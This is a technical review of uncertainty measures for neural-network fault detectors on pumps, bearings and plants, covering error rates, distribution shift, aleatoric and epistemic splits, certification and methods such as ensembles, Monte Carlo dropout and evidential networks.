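# Uncertainty measures for neural network fault detectors in safety-critical industry: what they can and cannot certify

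## Fault detection, its two errors and two ways of dividing uncertainty

Fault detection means deciding, from sensor readings, whether a machine or an industrial process is behaving normally. Engineers traditionally did this with physical equations and fixed limits. Neural networks now do some of it, on pumps, bearings, aircraft sensors and chemical plants, because a network can learn a machine's normal behaviour from its records without anyone writing down the physics. Many of these networks output a predictive distribution, meaning probabilities for the values or classes that one input might have, and engineers derive measures of uncertainty from it. Where a failure can injure people, a plant's owner would like to base a safety claim on those measures. Only some of them can support such a claim, and the field's terminology makes it easy to confuse them with the others.

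*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of at least one property of a system from its acceptable condition. A failure is a permanent interruption of the system's ability to do its job. For example, a worn seal in a pump is a fault, which becomes a failure if the pump can no longer pump. A detector is useful if it finds the worn seal before that happens. Diagnosis follows detection and determines the kind, size and location of the fault.

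### Two designs on one pump

In *Detection of Anomalies and Faults in Industrial IoT Systems by Data Mining* (2020), Sadeghi Garmaroodi, Farivar and colleagues built both common designs for a water purification unit at a pharmaceutical company. Six sensors recorded pressure and conductivity once a minute. A pump in the unit, with a pressure sensor on either side, takes in water at varying pressure and delivers it at a nearly constant pressure of about 15 bar.

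In the residual design, a network trains only on data from the healthy machine. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted one, $r = y - \hat{y}$, and the detector raises an alarm when $|r|$ exceeds a threshold $J$. For the pump, the team trained a small network to estimate the outlet pressure, using three quarters of 1,500 healthy samples. On healthy data the residual never exceeded 0.13 bar, so the team proposed 0.13 bar as a fixed threshold. They then fed the network records from before the unit's overhaul, when the unit was delivering too little water and the water quality was too low. The residual "eventually" crossed the threshold. The machine was already faulty when that recording began, so any sample before the crossing counts as a miss.

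The design does not require a neural network. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) uses linear regression to predict each pressure sensor's reading from all the others in a water network, and raises an alarm if any residual exceeds a threshold. The threshold is slightly above the largest residual seen in a fault-free period.

The other design is a classifier, which trains on labelled examples of healthy and faulty operation and assigns each new sample to a class. *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance* (2025) describes a pump whose vibration recordings are labelled normal, overpressure or cavitation (vapour bubbles forming in the liquid). The pump cavitated whenever suction pressure fell below 0.75 bar. On the purification unit, Sadeghi Garmaroodi's team trained several classifiers on samples from before and after the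 overhaul, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. That score deserves little weight because all the samples came from one machine, the faulty ones when it was worn and badly calibrated and the healthy ones weeks or months later. Anything that differed between the two periods would have separated them.

A classifier can name the fault, which a single residual cannot, but it needs examples of faults to learn from. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, train on healthy data alone because fault data are expensive and, early in a system's life, scarce. Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps*, faced the same shortage with a large pump at a petrochemical plant in the Gulf. None of the pump's five measured quantities had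 exceeded its engineering limit in the available data, so they created artificial faults by raising one reading at a time to roughly 15–35% above the limit. Their best classifiers scored close to 100%, but the labels came from thresholds on the same readings the classifiers received, so the score mostly shows that a classifier can relearn a threshold.

### False alarms and missed detections

A detector can be wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

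$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{healthy samples reported as faulty}}{\text{all healthy samples}}$$

$$\text{missed detection rate} = \frac{\text{faulty samples reported as healthy}}{\text{all faulty samples}}$$

The two error rates have different denominators, and healthy samples usually far outnumber faulty ones. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when the detector misses nearly every fault. One of the classifiers that Alghtus and colleagues tested, a support vector machine (an older method, not a neural network), was 97–99% accurate on the real pump data but found none of the early warnings on the flow sensor.

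Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A higher $J$ absorbs more measurement noise and causes fewer false alarms, and more faults slip beneath it. No single value suits every machine, since the best one depends on the pump, the surrounding system and the noise of the sensors, as *Modeling and Physics-Enhanced Fault Detection in Wastewater Pump Stations* (2025) points out. If $\pi$ is the share of samples that are faulty, and $c_F$ and $c_M$ are the costs of a false alarm and a miss, the expected cost per sample is

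$$c_F\,(1-\pi)\times\text{false alarm rate} \;+\; c_M\,\pi\times\text{missed detection rate}.$$

Suppose one sample in a thousand is faulty and the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. Misses and false alarms then add equally to the expected cost only if a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm. In ordinary maintenance a miss may well cost less than that, so a fairly tolerant threshold makes sense.

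French nuclear plants offer an intermediate case. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) concerns the Blayais site, where leaves carried by two rivers clog the filters on the cooling-water intake. Undetected clogging can trigger an automatic reactor shutdown, which is expensive because the plant loses generation, the restart is delayed and specialist crews must be called out. But the shutdown is also a layer of protection if the detector misses the clogging.

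Where no such layer exists, the harm from a missed fault has no obvious limit. A missed fault can spread quickly through a plant and damage equipment and the environment, according to *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework* (2026). Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* that a single undetected error in safety-critical inspection can be catastrophic. Few people would accept a permanent injury in exchange for any number of afternoons saved on unnecessary inspections. Safety claims therefore usually set a separate limit on missed detections, so that a low false alarm rate cannot offset them.

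False alarms still do harm, and they do more of it in diagnosis than one might expect. Mohammadi and colleagues use a logic that starts from all possible faults and removes those that conflict with the alarms. The true fault stays on the list while no alarm sounds, but a false alarm can remove it, and the engineer then looks in the wrong place.

### When the data change

Both rates describe how a detector performs on a particular dataset. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector receives in use and the data it was trained and tested on, occurs constantly in industry.

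A new load is the clearest case. Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and reliable deep transfer learning for intelligent fault detection*, trained a standard network on bearing vibrations at one shaft speed and tested it at another. The four speeds ran from 1,730 to 1,797 revolutions per minute, a spread of under 4%. The network averaged 75.59% accuracy across the twelve pairings of training and test speeds, and 66.77% in the worst pairing. Their own method, which also used 600 samples from the new speed, averaged 90.34%, so much of the shortfall probably came from the change of speed. A residual detector has a related weakness. If its network was not trained on data from a healthy pump at high load, its prediction there may be off by more than the threshold, which sets off a false alarm.

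Ageing acts more slowly. Kafunah (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware fault diagnosis for safety-related industrial systems*, identifies gradual change in operating conditions as a significant cause of poorer performance in fault-diagnosis networks. If an outlet sensor in the purification unit drifted upward by 0.01 bar a month, the drift alone would cross the 0.13 bar threshold after a little over a year and trip the alarm, even with the pump working normally. Sadeghi Garmaroodi and colleagues also tried a threshold that follows the recent average and spread of the residual. Such a threshold would adjust to the drift, but they warn that if the window is too short, it adapts to any change, including a fault.

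Classifiers are the detectors most vulnerable to new types of fault, because they have no class for them and may label them "normal". Li and colleagues tested their method on an "emerging" fault in an aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor. The fault was absent from the original training data, and the method recognised about 93% of the test samples with it, but only after training on 114 examples. The experiment therefore shows how fast a network can learn a new fault from a few examples, but not how it would treat the first one.

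Engineers call inputs like these out-of-distribution samples. The term is imprecise because it is often unclear which distribution to check a sample against. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes deciding whether a sample is out-of-distribution by how well the model performs on it. This criterion is closer to what a plant operator needs, but it is harder to establish in advance.

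### Noise and lack of knowledge

Researchers commonly divide prediction uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the system or its sensors. If a pressure gauge jitters by 0.05 bar, the next reading will be uncertain by about that much no matter how many readings the network was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when a pump runs at a load missing from the training data. Suitable data could reduce this kind of uncertainty.

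More data removes epistemic uncertainty only if the data are suitable, a condition that textbook definitions often omit. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which all training data come from condition A, where the labels are coin flips. In condition B, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything in A. A prediction for B is uncertain by exactly one bit whether the model has seen ten samples from A or ten million, but a single observation in B removes that uncertainty. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove.

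A new load and an unseen fault can both require data from conditions not yet recorded. A network may learn nothing about high load from another year of records at low load, but it would learn something from one test run at high load. A few stray samples from the new condition help only slowly. In a noisy version of Young's example, the number of samples needed grows as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the share of the data that comes from the new condition.

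The split between noise and ignorance also depends on the modeller's choices. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention because the same variability can count as either, depending on the type of model and its inputs. For example, pressure swings caused by water temperature appear as noise if a network has no temperature input, but the network can learn them if it does. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two terms now have too many meanings and that the field should replace them. Both terms remain in general use, and the fault-detection literature depends on them.

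### The whole detector or one reading

Uncertainty measures also differ in what they describe. A model-level measure is computed over a whole dataset and describes the detector in general. Examples are the missed detection rate and the calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies). A sample-level measure is computed for one input and describes how uncertain the detector is about that input. Both kinds can concern noise or lack of knowledge. The table uses the example of a pump monitored by several separately trained networks, each of which predicts the pressure and its noise.

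| | Aleatoric: noise | Epistemic: lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-level**: one number for a dataset | Predicted noise, averaged over a month of readings | Disagreement among the networks, averaged over the same month |
| **Sample-level**: one number for one input | Predicted noise in the reading at 14:05 | Disagreement among the networks about the reading at 14:05 |

Error rates are model-level and belong to neither column, because a miss counts the same whether noise or ignorance caused it.

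The phrase "model uncertainty" causes most of the confusion. In the literature it usually means epistemic uncertainty about a single prediction (the bottom right cell), although it sounds like a judgement of the whole model. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), for instance, uses "epistemic uncertainty" and "model uncertainty" as synonyms for the model's confidence in its prediction. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares physicists' usage with that of machine-learning researchers, helps explain why. Machine-learning researchers usually use "the model" to mean the trained network, and "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about its parameters. Every input passes through the same parameters, but uncertainty about them affects some predictions much more than others, so the score has to be calculated for each input.

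A few authors do separate the levels explicitly. Li and colleagues distinguish "global" from "local" uncertainty. They measure local uncertainty for each sample. The network draws 100 random variants of its internal representation of the sample, and the spread of the resulting class probabilities shows how stable the classification is.

Their global uncertainty is the variance of one internal random variable shared by all samples. They describe it as indicating the model's average output error over the dataset, but their own results make that hard to accept. On the twelve bearing tasks, the larger of two networks was more accurate every time (90.34% against 86.97% on average), yet its global uncertainty was higher in ten of the twelve (0.38 against 0.32 on average). The variance did fall during training as accuracy rose, and it was higher on the harder aircraft tasks. It seems to vary with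 network size and task difficulty, as the team also says, and it cannot be used as an error rate.

In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, a paper on classifying blood cells, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) divide uncertainty differently, into three sources. The first is model fit, the general capability of the model. The other two depend on the situation: the quality of the input, and whether the model is operating within its intended scope. They call it naive to use the error rate on a test set as the uncertainty of every output, since that rate covers only model fit. The scheme comes from earlier work by Kläs and Vollmer, which *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) summarises. For a pump, a fouled sensor would be a problem of input quality, and applying the model to a different pump would be a problem of scope.

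### What it means to certify

Certifying means supporting a stated safety claim with evidence whose assumptions and confidence level are explicit. The claim may be about an error rate, a single output or a whole detector, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

The most tractable claim is about a rate, for example that the detector misses at most 1% of seal faults on pumps of this type at these loads, with 95% confidence. Detecting 299 faults without a miss would support this claim if the faults were independent draws from those conditions, because a detector that missed 1% of faults would catch all 299 with probability $0.99^{299}$, just under 0.05. Independence is difficult to achieve. The purification unit's 15,000 faulty samples were minute-by-minute records of one worn machine, so for this purpose they are closer to one fault than to 15,000. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault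 Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (Mei and Li, 2025) pursues claims of this type with conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled data to build sets of answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate.

A single output is either right or wrong, so a probability attached to it has to come from a group of similar cases. Jöckel and colleagues define these groups with a decision tree that sorts inputs into regions of similar difficulty. Each input receives the error estimate for its region, adjusted upward so that it holds at 99% confidence. They still certify a rate, but for a smaller and more relevant population. A disagreement score from several networks can't be treated as an error rate until someone checks it against real errors.

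Certification sets the strictest requirements for a detector. Its error rates must be acceptable in every condition within its scope, and there must be a dependable way to tell when it is operating outside that scope. Sample-level scores are usually proposed for this second requirement. The 2024 certification framework identifies a basic difficulty with them, which is that an uncertainty estimate is itself an output of the model. Engineers can verify the estimate on the data they have, but on an unfamiliar input it can be wrong for the same reason as the prediction. The detector may then report with high confidence that a faulty machine is healthy.

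## How a network outputs a distribution and how its spread is divided

The meaning of an uncertainty estimate depends on how the network learned to produce it. Regression is the simplest case. An ordinary regression network returns one number for an input $x$, such as the expected outlet pressure of a healthy pump. A probabilistic regression network returns a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which define a normal (Gaussian) distribution over the possible pressures.

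### What the variance learns

Adding the second output takes one more output unit and a function that keeps its value positive. Training it is harder because the data contain only one measured pressure $y$ for each input and no true variance, so the network must learn the spread from those measurements alone.

The usual method is to choose the network's parameters so that the measured values are as probable as possible under the predicted distributions. Taking the logarithm of the normal density, changing its sign and dropping a constant gives the Gaussian negative log-likelihood for one sample:

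$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\sigma^2 + \frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad r = y-\mu(x)$$

Here $r$ is the residual and $\sigma^2$ is the variance predicted for the input $x$. Training lowers the average of this loss over the data. The second term penalises errors, but less so where the predicted variance is large. The first term grows with the variance, so predicting a huge variance everywhere does not lower the loss. If the variance is fixed at 1, only the squared error matters, as Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß (2026) point out in *Gaussian Neural Networks*, so ordinary regression is a special case.

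To see what the variance learns, hold the mean fixed and differentiate, as *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) does:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared residual, so for a residual of 0.2 bar the best variance is 0.04 bar². A variance four times too small raises the loss by 0.81, while one four times too large raises it by only 0.32, so the loss penalises overconfidence more than equal overcaution. Unless the network memorises individual readings, it cannot match each squared residual separately, and its predicted variance settles near the average squared residual over many similar inputs.

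That average includes error in the predicted mean as well as noise. If the sensor noise has a variance of 0.04 bar² and the predicted mean is off by 0.1 bar, the average squared residual is $0.04 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$ bar². In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) write that the variance absorbs the whole residual error, which is then treated as aleatoric. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß therefore question the common assumption that such an output measures only aleatoric uncertainty.

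The variance also reflects only errors that occurred during training. The loss does not constrain it at loads with no training data, so the variance the network outputs there is an extrapolation.

### Training the mean before the variance

Mohammadi and colleagues, who build residual detectors for industrial systems, train the mean output before the spread output. Each of their networks has a recurrent layer, which carries a memory of earlier readings, followed by one output layer for the mean and one for the spread. They first train the recurrent and mean layers on squared error. The network has to run on its own earlier predictions, so they start with short sequences and gradually lengthen them. They then freeze everything that affects the mean and train the spread layer using the Gaussian loss.

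They explain this order briefly, as a way to warm up the network. A fuller reason comes from the loss's derivative with respect to the mean, $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. Dividing by the variance makes the correction for an error of 0.2 bar 100 times weaker where the predicted variance is 1 than where it is 0.01. If both outputs train together from the start, the network predicts a large variance in any region it fits badly at first. This weakens the corrections there, so the bad fit persists.

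Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, produced this failure with a sine wave of height 0.4 and noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error alone reached the best fit in about 100,000 updates, while joint training had still not fitted the whole wave after 10 million. By then the badly fitted points carried roughly a hundredth of the weight they would have had under equal weighting. In a more realistic test, on predicting the motion of physical objects, the network assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the data, which then had little effect on training. Those points mattered most because they captured the interactions between objects. A detector trained this way could treat a difficult operating condition as a noisy one.

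Down-weighting noisy data helps when the data really are noisy. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), an early work that modelled both kinds of uncertainty in one network, attributes performance gains of 1–3% to this effect. Early in training, however, the predicted variance mostly reflects what the network has not yet learned.

Training the mean first avoids the problem. The idea dates from 1994, when Nix and Weigend introduced networks with a variance output. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) tested it on seven standard datasets in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*. Training the mean first cut the typical error from 8.87 to 1.00 on a small yacht dataset, but made little difference on several others. They also compared freezing the mean after this warm-up with training both outputs together, and found that neither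 was clearly better.

*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) gives a theoretical argument for keeping the mean and variance apart. With a single reading, a best-fitting variance exists only if the mean is known. If the mean can move too, it can land exactly on the reading while the variance shrinks towards zero, and the likelihood then grows without limit. Freezing the mean also meets a criterion from *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) that adding a variance output should not make the mean less accurate than in a network without one.

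Sluijterman and colleagues gave the mean and the variance separate sub-networks, so their result on freezing does not carry over directly to the design that Mohammadi and colleagues use, which puts a spread layer on top of a frozen recurrent layer. That spread layer can use only the features the network learned for predicting the mean. For example, pressure readings may jitter more when a nearby valve vibrates, while their average stays the same. Squared-error training does not push the network to keep information about the valve. Jordahn and colleagues address this problem by feeding the variance output from intermediate layers, which keep more of the original information.

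The order of training also does not prevent memorisation. A large network can fit every training point, including the noise, which drives both the residuals and the learned variance towards zero. If the typical residual is 0.05 bar on the training data and 0.2 bar on new data, the learned variance is 16 times too small, and any alarm threshold based on it will be too tight. Jordahn and colleagues found that several existing methods worked well with the variance recalibrated on held-out data, and very badly without recalibration. Their own method fits the variance entirely on held-out data. Mohammadi and colleagues apparently use the same healthy training data for both phases, so their method depends on the mean network not having memorised it.

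### Splitting the variance of several networks

Unlike a single network with a variance output, an ensemble provides a separate measure of uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, because its members' predictions can differ. Suppose $M$ networks each predict a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the same input. Their combined prediction is the distribution of a value $Y$ drawn from one member's distribution, with each member equally likely to be chosen. The mean of $Y$ is $\mu_*$, the average of the members' means.

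For one member, the average of $Y^2$ is $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. Averaging over the members and subtracting $\mu_*^2$ gives the variance of $Y$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\right)-\mu_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

By the law of total variance, the variance of an ensemble's prediction is the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. The aleatoric part is the average variance that the members predict, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. For example, five networks might predict the outlet pressure of a pump, each with a variance of 0.04 bar², at a load from the training data and at a much higher one.

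| | Members' means (bar) | Aleatoric (bar²) | Epistemic (bar²) | Total (bar²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar load | 10.0, 10.2, 9.8, 10.1, 9.9 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Unfamiliar load | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 2.04 |

At the familiar load, the five predictions differ from their average of 10.0 bar by 0, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 bar. The squares of these differences add up to 0.10, and dividing by five gives 0.02. At the unfamiliar load, the squares add up to 10, and dividing by five gives 2.0. The combined prediction is 10 bar at both loads, but its standard deviation rises from about 0.24 to 1.43 bar. If all five networks had predicted 10.0 bar at the unfamiliar load, the epistemic part would have been zero, whatever the true pressure was.

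The split holds for any distributions with finite variances. Replacing the mixture of five distributions with a single normal distribution of the same mean and variance, as Mohammadi and colleagues do, is an approximation. At the familiar load, the mixture and the normal distribution are nearly the same. At the unfamiliar load, the mixture has five narrow peaks 1 bar apart, but the normal distribution also gives substantial probability to the gaps between them.

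Five members also give only a rough estimate of the epistemic part. If the means of $M$ members were independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimate would typically be off by a fraction $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$ of its average value, which is about 70% for five members. A single epistemic value of 0.02 is therefore hard to distinguish from 0.03, but easy to distinguish from 2.0.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, split uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts on tabular data. They created a distribution shift by removing the most extreme values of two input columns from the training data and testing on them. On California housing data, scaled from 0 to 1, the shift raised an ensemble's epistemic part from 0.001 to 0.386 and its aleatoric part from 0.010 to 0.031. A single network had no epistemic part, and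 its predicted variance rose from 0.011 to 0.044.

The shift raised the ensemble's predicted variance far more than its squared error. The predicted total variance was 0.417, while the typical error rose to about 0.18, or roughly 0.03 when squared. Before the shift, predicted variance and squared error had nearly matched. On a second dataset, about diabetes, the same procedure barely changed either the epistemic part of the variance or the error.

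In forecasts over several steps, each prediction becomes an input to the next, so uncertainty accumulates. Blørstad and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by simulation. They draw a value from a member's predicted distribution, feed it back into the same member, and repeat until they have a whole trajectory. The spread of 2,000 such trajectories gives the uncertainty at each step. Mohammadi and colleagues also feed their networks' predictions back in as inputs, but they apply the split directly to the means and variances at the current step.

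### Splitting the entropy of a classifier

A classifier outputs probabilities for its classes, with no separate variance, so the usual measure of spread is entropy. For class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c\log_2 p_c ,$$

measured in bits. With two classes, entropy runs from 0, when one class is certain, to 1, when both are equally likely. If $\bar p$ is the average of the members' probabilities, the split is

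$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The epistemic part, called mutual information, is the average amount one would learn about the class from finding out which member made the prediction, and it is zero when all members predict the same probabilities.

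In this example, four networks decide whether a pump is running normally or cavitating. The table gives each network's probability of cavitation for three recordings.

| | Probability of cavitation | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All undecided | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Confident disagreement | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
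| Mild disagreement | 0.60, 0.60, 0.40, 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The averaged prediction is 50% for each recording, so total entropy does not distinguish them. When the networks are all undecided, the signal itself may be ambiguous, for instance because the pump is on the edge of cavitating, and more training data of the same kind might not help. When the networks confidently disagree, they have learned conflicting rules, and labelled recordings from similar conditions would probably show which rule is right.

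The row for mild disagreement shows a weakness of the measure. Two networks favour one class and two favour the other, yet the epistemic part is only 0.03 bits. In their survey of uncertainty methods, Gillis and Trappenberg report a similar criticism from Wimmer and colleagues, that mutual information can stay low when the members' predictions differ but each is spread across the classes.

An alternative is to compare the members pair by pair using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the mild disagreement, the divergence averaged over all pairs is still only 0.06 bits. It also has no upper limit. If the confident networks moved from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.999 and 0.001, the average divergence would rise from 1.9 to 5.0 bits, while the mutual information would rise from 0.71 to 0.99 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg discuss a bounded version,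 the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is more stable and less sensitive.

### Where the several predictions come from

Both splits need several predictions for the same input. In principle these come from Bayesian statistics. Instead of choosing one setting $w$ of the network's weights, one averages over every possible setting, each weighted by its probability given the training data $D$:

$$p(y\mid x,D) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

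Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network, so practical methods replace it with an average over a few settings. The methods differ in where those settings come from.

**Monte Carlo dropout** gets multiple predictions from a single trained network. Dropout was originally a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each update, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units are active after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they keep switching off at random during use. The engineer runs the same input through the network many times, and each pass uses a slightly different network, so the predictions vary. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave the procedure its theoretical basis by showing that training with dropout can be read as approximate Bayesian inference.

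Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) used this method in a bearing classifier with one healthy class and five fault classes (*Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*). They ran each vibration recording through the network ten times, the smallest number that gave stable results. Their network applies dropout just before the final layer, so all ten passes use the same features from the earlier layers. Gillis and Trappenberg report that restricting dropout to the last layer gives only part of the benefit of applying it throughout the network.

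Monte Carlo dropout is popular largely because it adds almost no training computation. Its main weakness is that the networks it samples are all variations of one trained network, so their outputs tend to differ too little on unfamiliar inputs. How much they differ also depends on the dropout rate, which engineers often choose for other reasons. If they raise the rate to prevent overfitting, the reported uncertainty changes too, even though the machine and the data are the same.

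**Bayesian neural networks** learn a probability distribution for each weight. In the common variational version, every weight has a mean and a standard deviation, and training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big],$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution of the weights, $p(w)$ is the distribution assumed before seeing any data, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term keeps the weights close to the initial assumption, and the second rewards them for explaining the data. At use, the engineer draws a complete set of weights from $q$, runs the input, and repeats.

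Zhou, Droguett and colleagues (2021) built a variational Bayesian network for bearing faults in *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications*. It turns each stretch of vibration into an image of frequency against time and classifies it. The network stores two numbers for each weight, which nearly doubles its size. The team chose this design over Monte Carlo dropout partly because researchers dispute whether dropout is Bayesian. But the variational method is also an approximation. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, it usually settles around one solution and misses quite different sets of weights that fit the data equally well. Sampling methods can represent the distribution more faithfully, but they require a great deal of computation for large networks.

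**Deep ensembles** are the most direct method. The engineer trains several networks on the same task from different random starting weights, runs the input through each, and compares the results. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, but their different starting weights can lead them to different answers elsewhere. Separate training runs tend to reach different solutions, and Gillis and Trappenberg give this as the main reason ensembles usually outperform the other two methods on standard benchmarks.

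The members are still not independent, since they learn from the same data and share any gaps or misleading correlations in it. Some engineers vary the members' design to make them more diverse. Jalayer and colleagues tested one ensemble of four identical networks and another that combined two different architectures.

The costs fall in different places. Gillis and Trappenberg give the following rough figures, relative to one ordinary network.

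| Method | What varies between predictions | Training cost | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | 1× | One pass per sample drawn |
| Bayesian network (variational) | Weights drawn from learned distributions | 2× | One pass per sample drawn |
| Deep ensemble | Separately trained weights | 1× per member | One pass per member |

An ensemble therefore takes the most computation to train, but it is not necessarily the slowest to run. Jalayer and colleagues used four networks in each ensemble and ten passes for each of the other methods, and their ensembles were faster. Speed hardly matters for pump pressure readings taken once a minute, but it may matter for vibration data sampled 12,000 times a second, where a new stretch of 512 points arrives every 43 milliseconds.

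An ensemble needs less memory if its members share most of their weights. In BatchEnsemble, all members use the same weight matrix in each layer, and each member has two vectors of its own, one to rescale the layer's inputs and one to rescale its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, an extra member adds 1,024 numbers instead of the 262,144 in a separate weight matrix.

Researchers disagree about whether such members differ enough. Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) found them nearly identical on image classification. Blørstad and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble matched full ensembles on tabular and time-series data, but their own split of the uncertainty suggests some caution. On the shifted housing data, BatchEnsemble was about as accurate as the full ensemble, but its epistemic part was 0.073, compared with 0.386 for the full ensemble. The smaller figure was closer to the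 truth because the full ensemble had greatly overestimated its error, but a threshold set for one method would still be badly wrong for the other.

### Scores from a single pass

Some methods avoid repeated predictions altogether. **Evidential networks** predict a distribution over the class probabilities themselves. For classification this is normally a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each class. The predicted probability of class $c$ is

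$$\bar p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\alpha_c .$$

The total $S$ describes how much evidence supports the prediction. For a pump classifier with two classes, parameters of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give a 50% chance of cavitation. With (1, 1), every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, as if the network had no evidence. With (50, 50), the probability is almost certainly close to one half, as if the network had been trained on many similar recordings and about half had been cavitation.

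The entropy split also applies here, and it requires no sampling because the average entropy under a Dirichlet distribution has an exact formula. The total is 1 bit in both cases, of which the epistemic part is 0.28 bits for (1, 1) and 0.007 bits for (50, 50). A single forward pass therefore gives a split that would otherwise require a very large ensemble.

It is difficult to train the network to output a sensible $S$. A label records which class was correct, but not how much evidence the network should have had, so the scale of $S$ depends heavily on an extra term that the designer adds to the loss. Gillis and Trappenberg list this sensitivity among the known weaknesses, along with overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. Prior networks, a related design, train on examples of unfamiliar data and learn to output little evidence for them. This works to the extent that the examples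 resemble the detector's later inputs, which is hard to ensure when the aim is to detect faults nobody has seen. Posterior networks do not need such examples because they estimate how common similar inputs were in the training data.

**Feature-space scores** measure that familiarity directly. Before its final layer, a network has converted the raw signal into a list of numbers $z$, called features. After training, the engineer records the features of the training samples and calculates their mean $m_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for each class (often with one matrix for all classes). The Mahalanobis distance of a new sample from class $c$ is then

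$$d_c = \sqrt{(z-m_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-m_c)} .$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a sample is from a class mean in standard deviations. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a new sample is 0.5 away from the class mean in each. Its Euclidean distance from the mean is 0.71, but its Mahalanobis distance is 5.0, almost entirely because of the feature that normally varies little. A sample far from every class is unfamiliar, whatever class probabilities the final layer assigns to it.

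Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) classifies samples by their distance from a centre for each class, so the same calculation gives both the prediction and the uncertainty score. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a density to the features and treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. It measures aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities. DDU therefore calculates the two uncertainties separately, whereas an ensemble divides one total into two parts.

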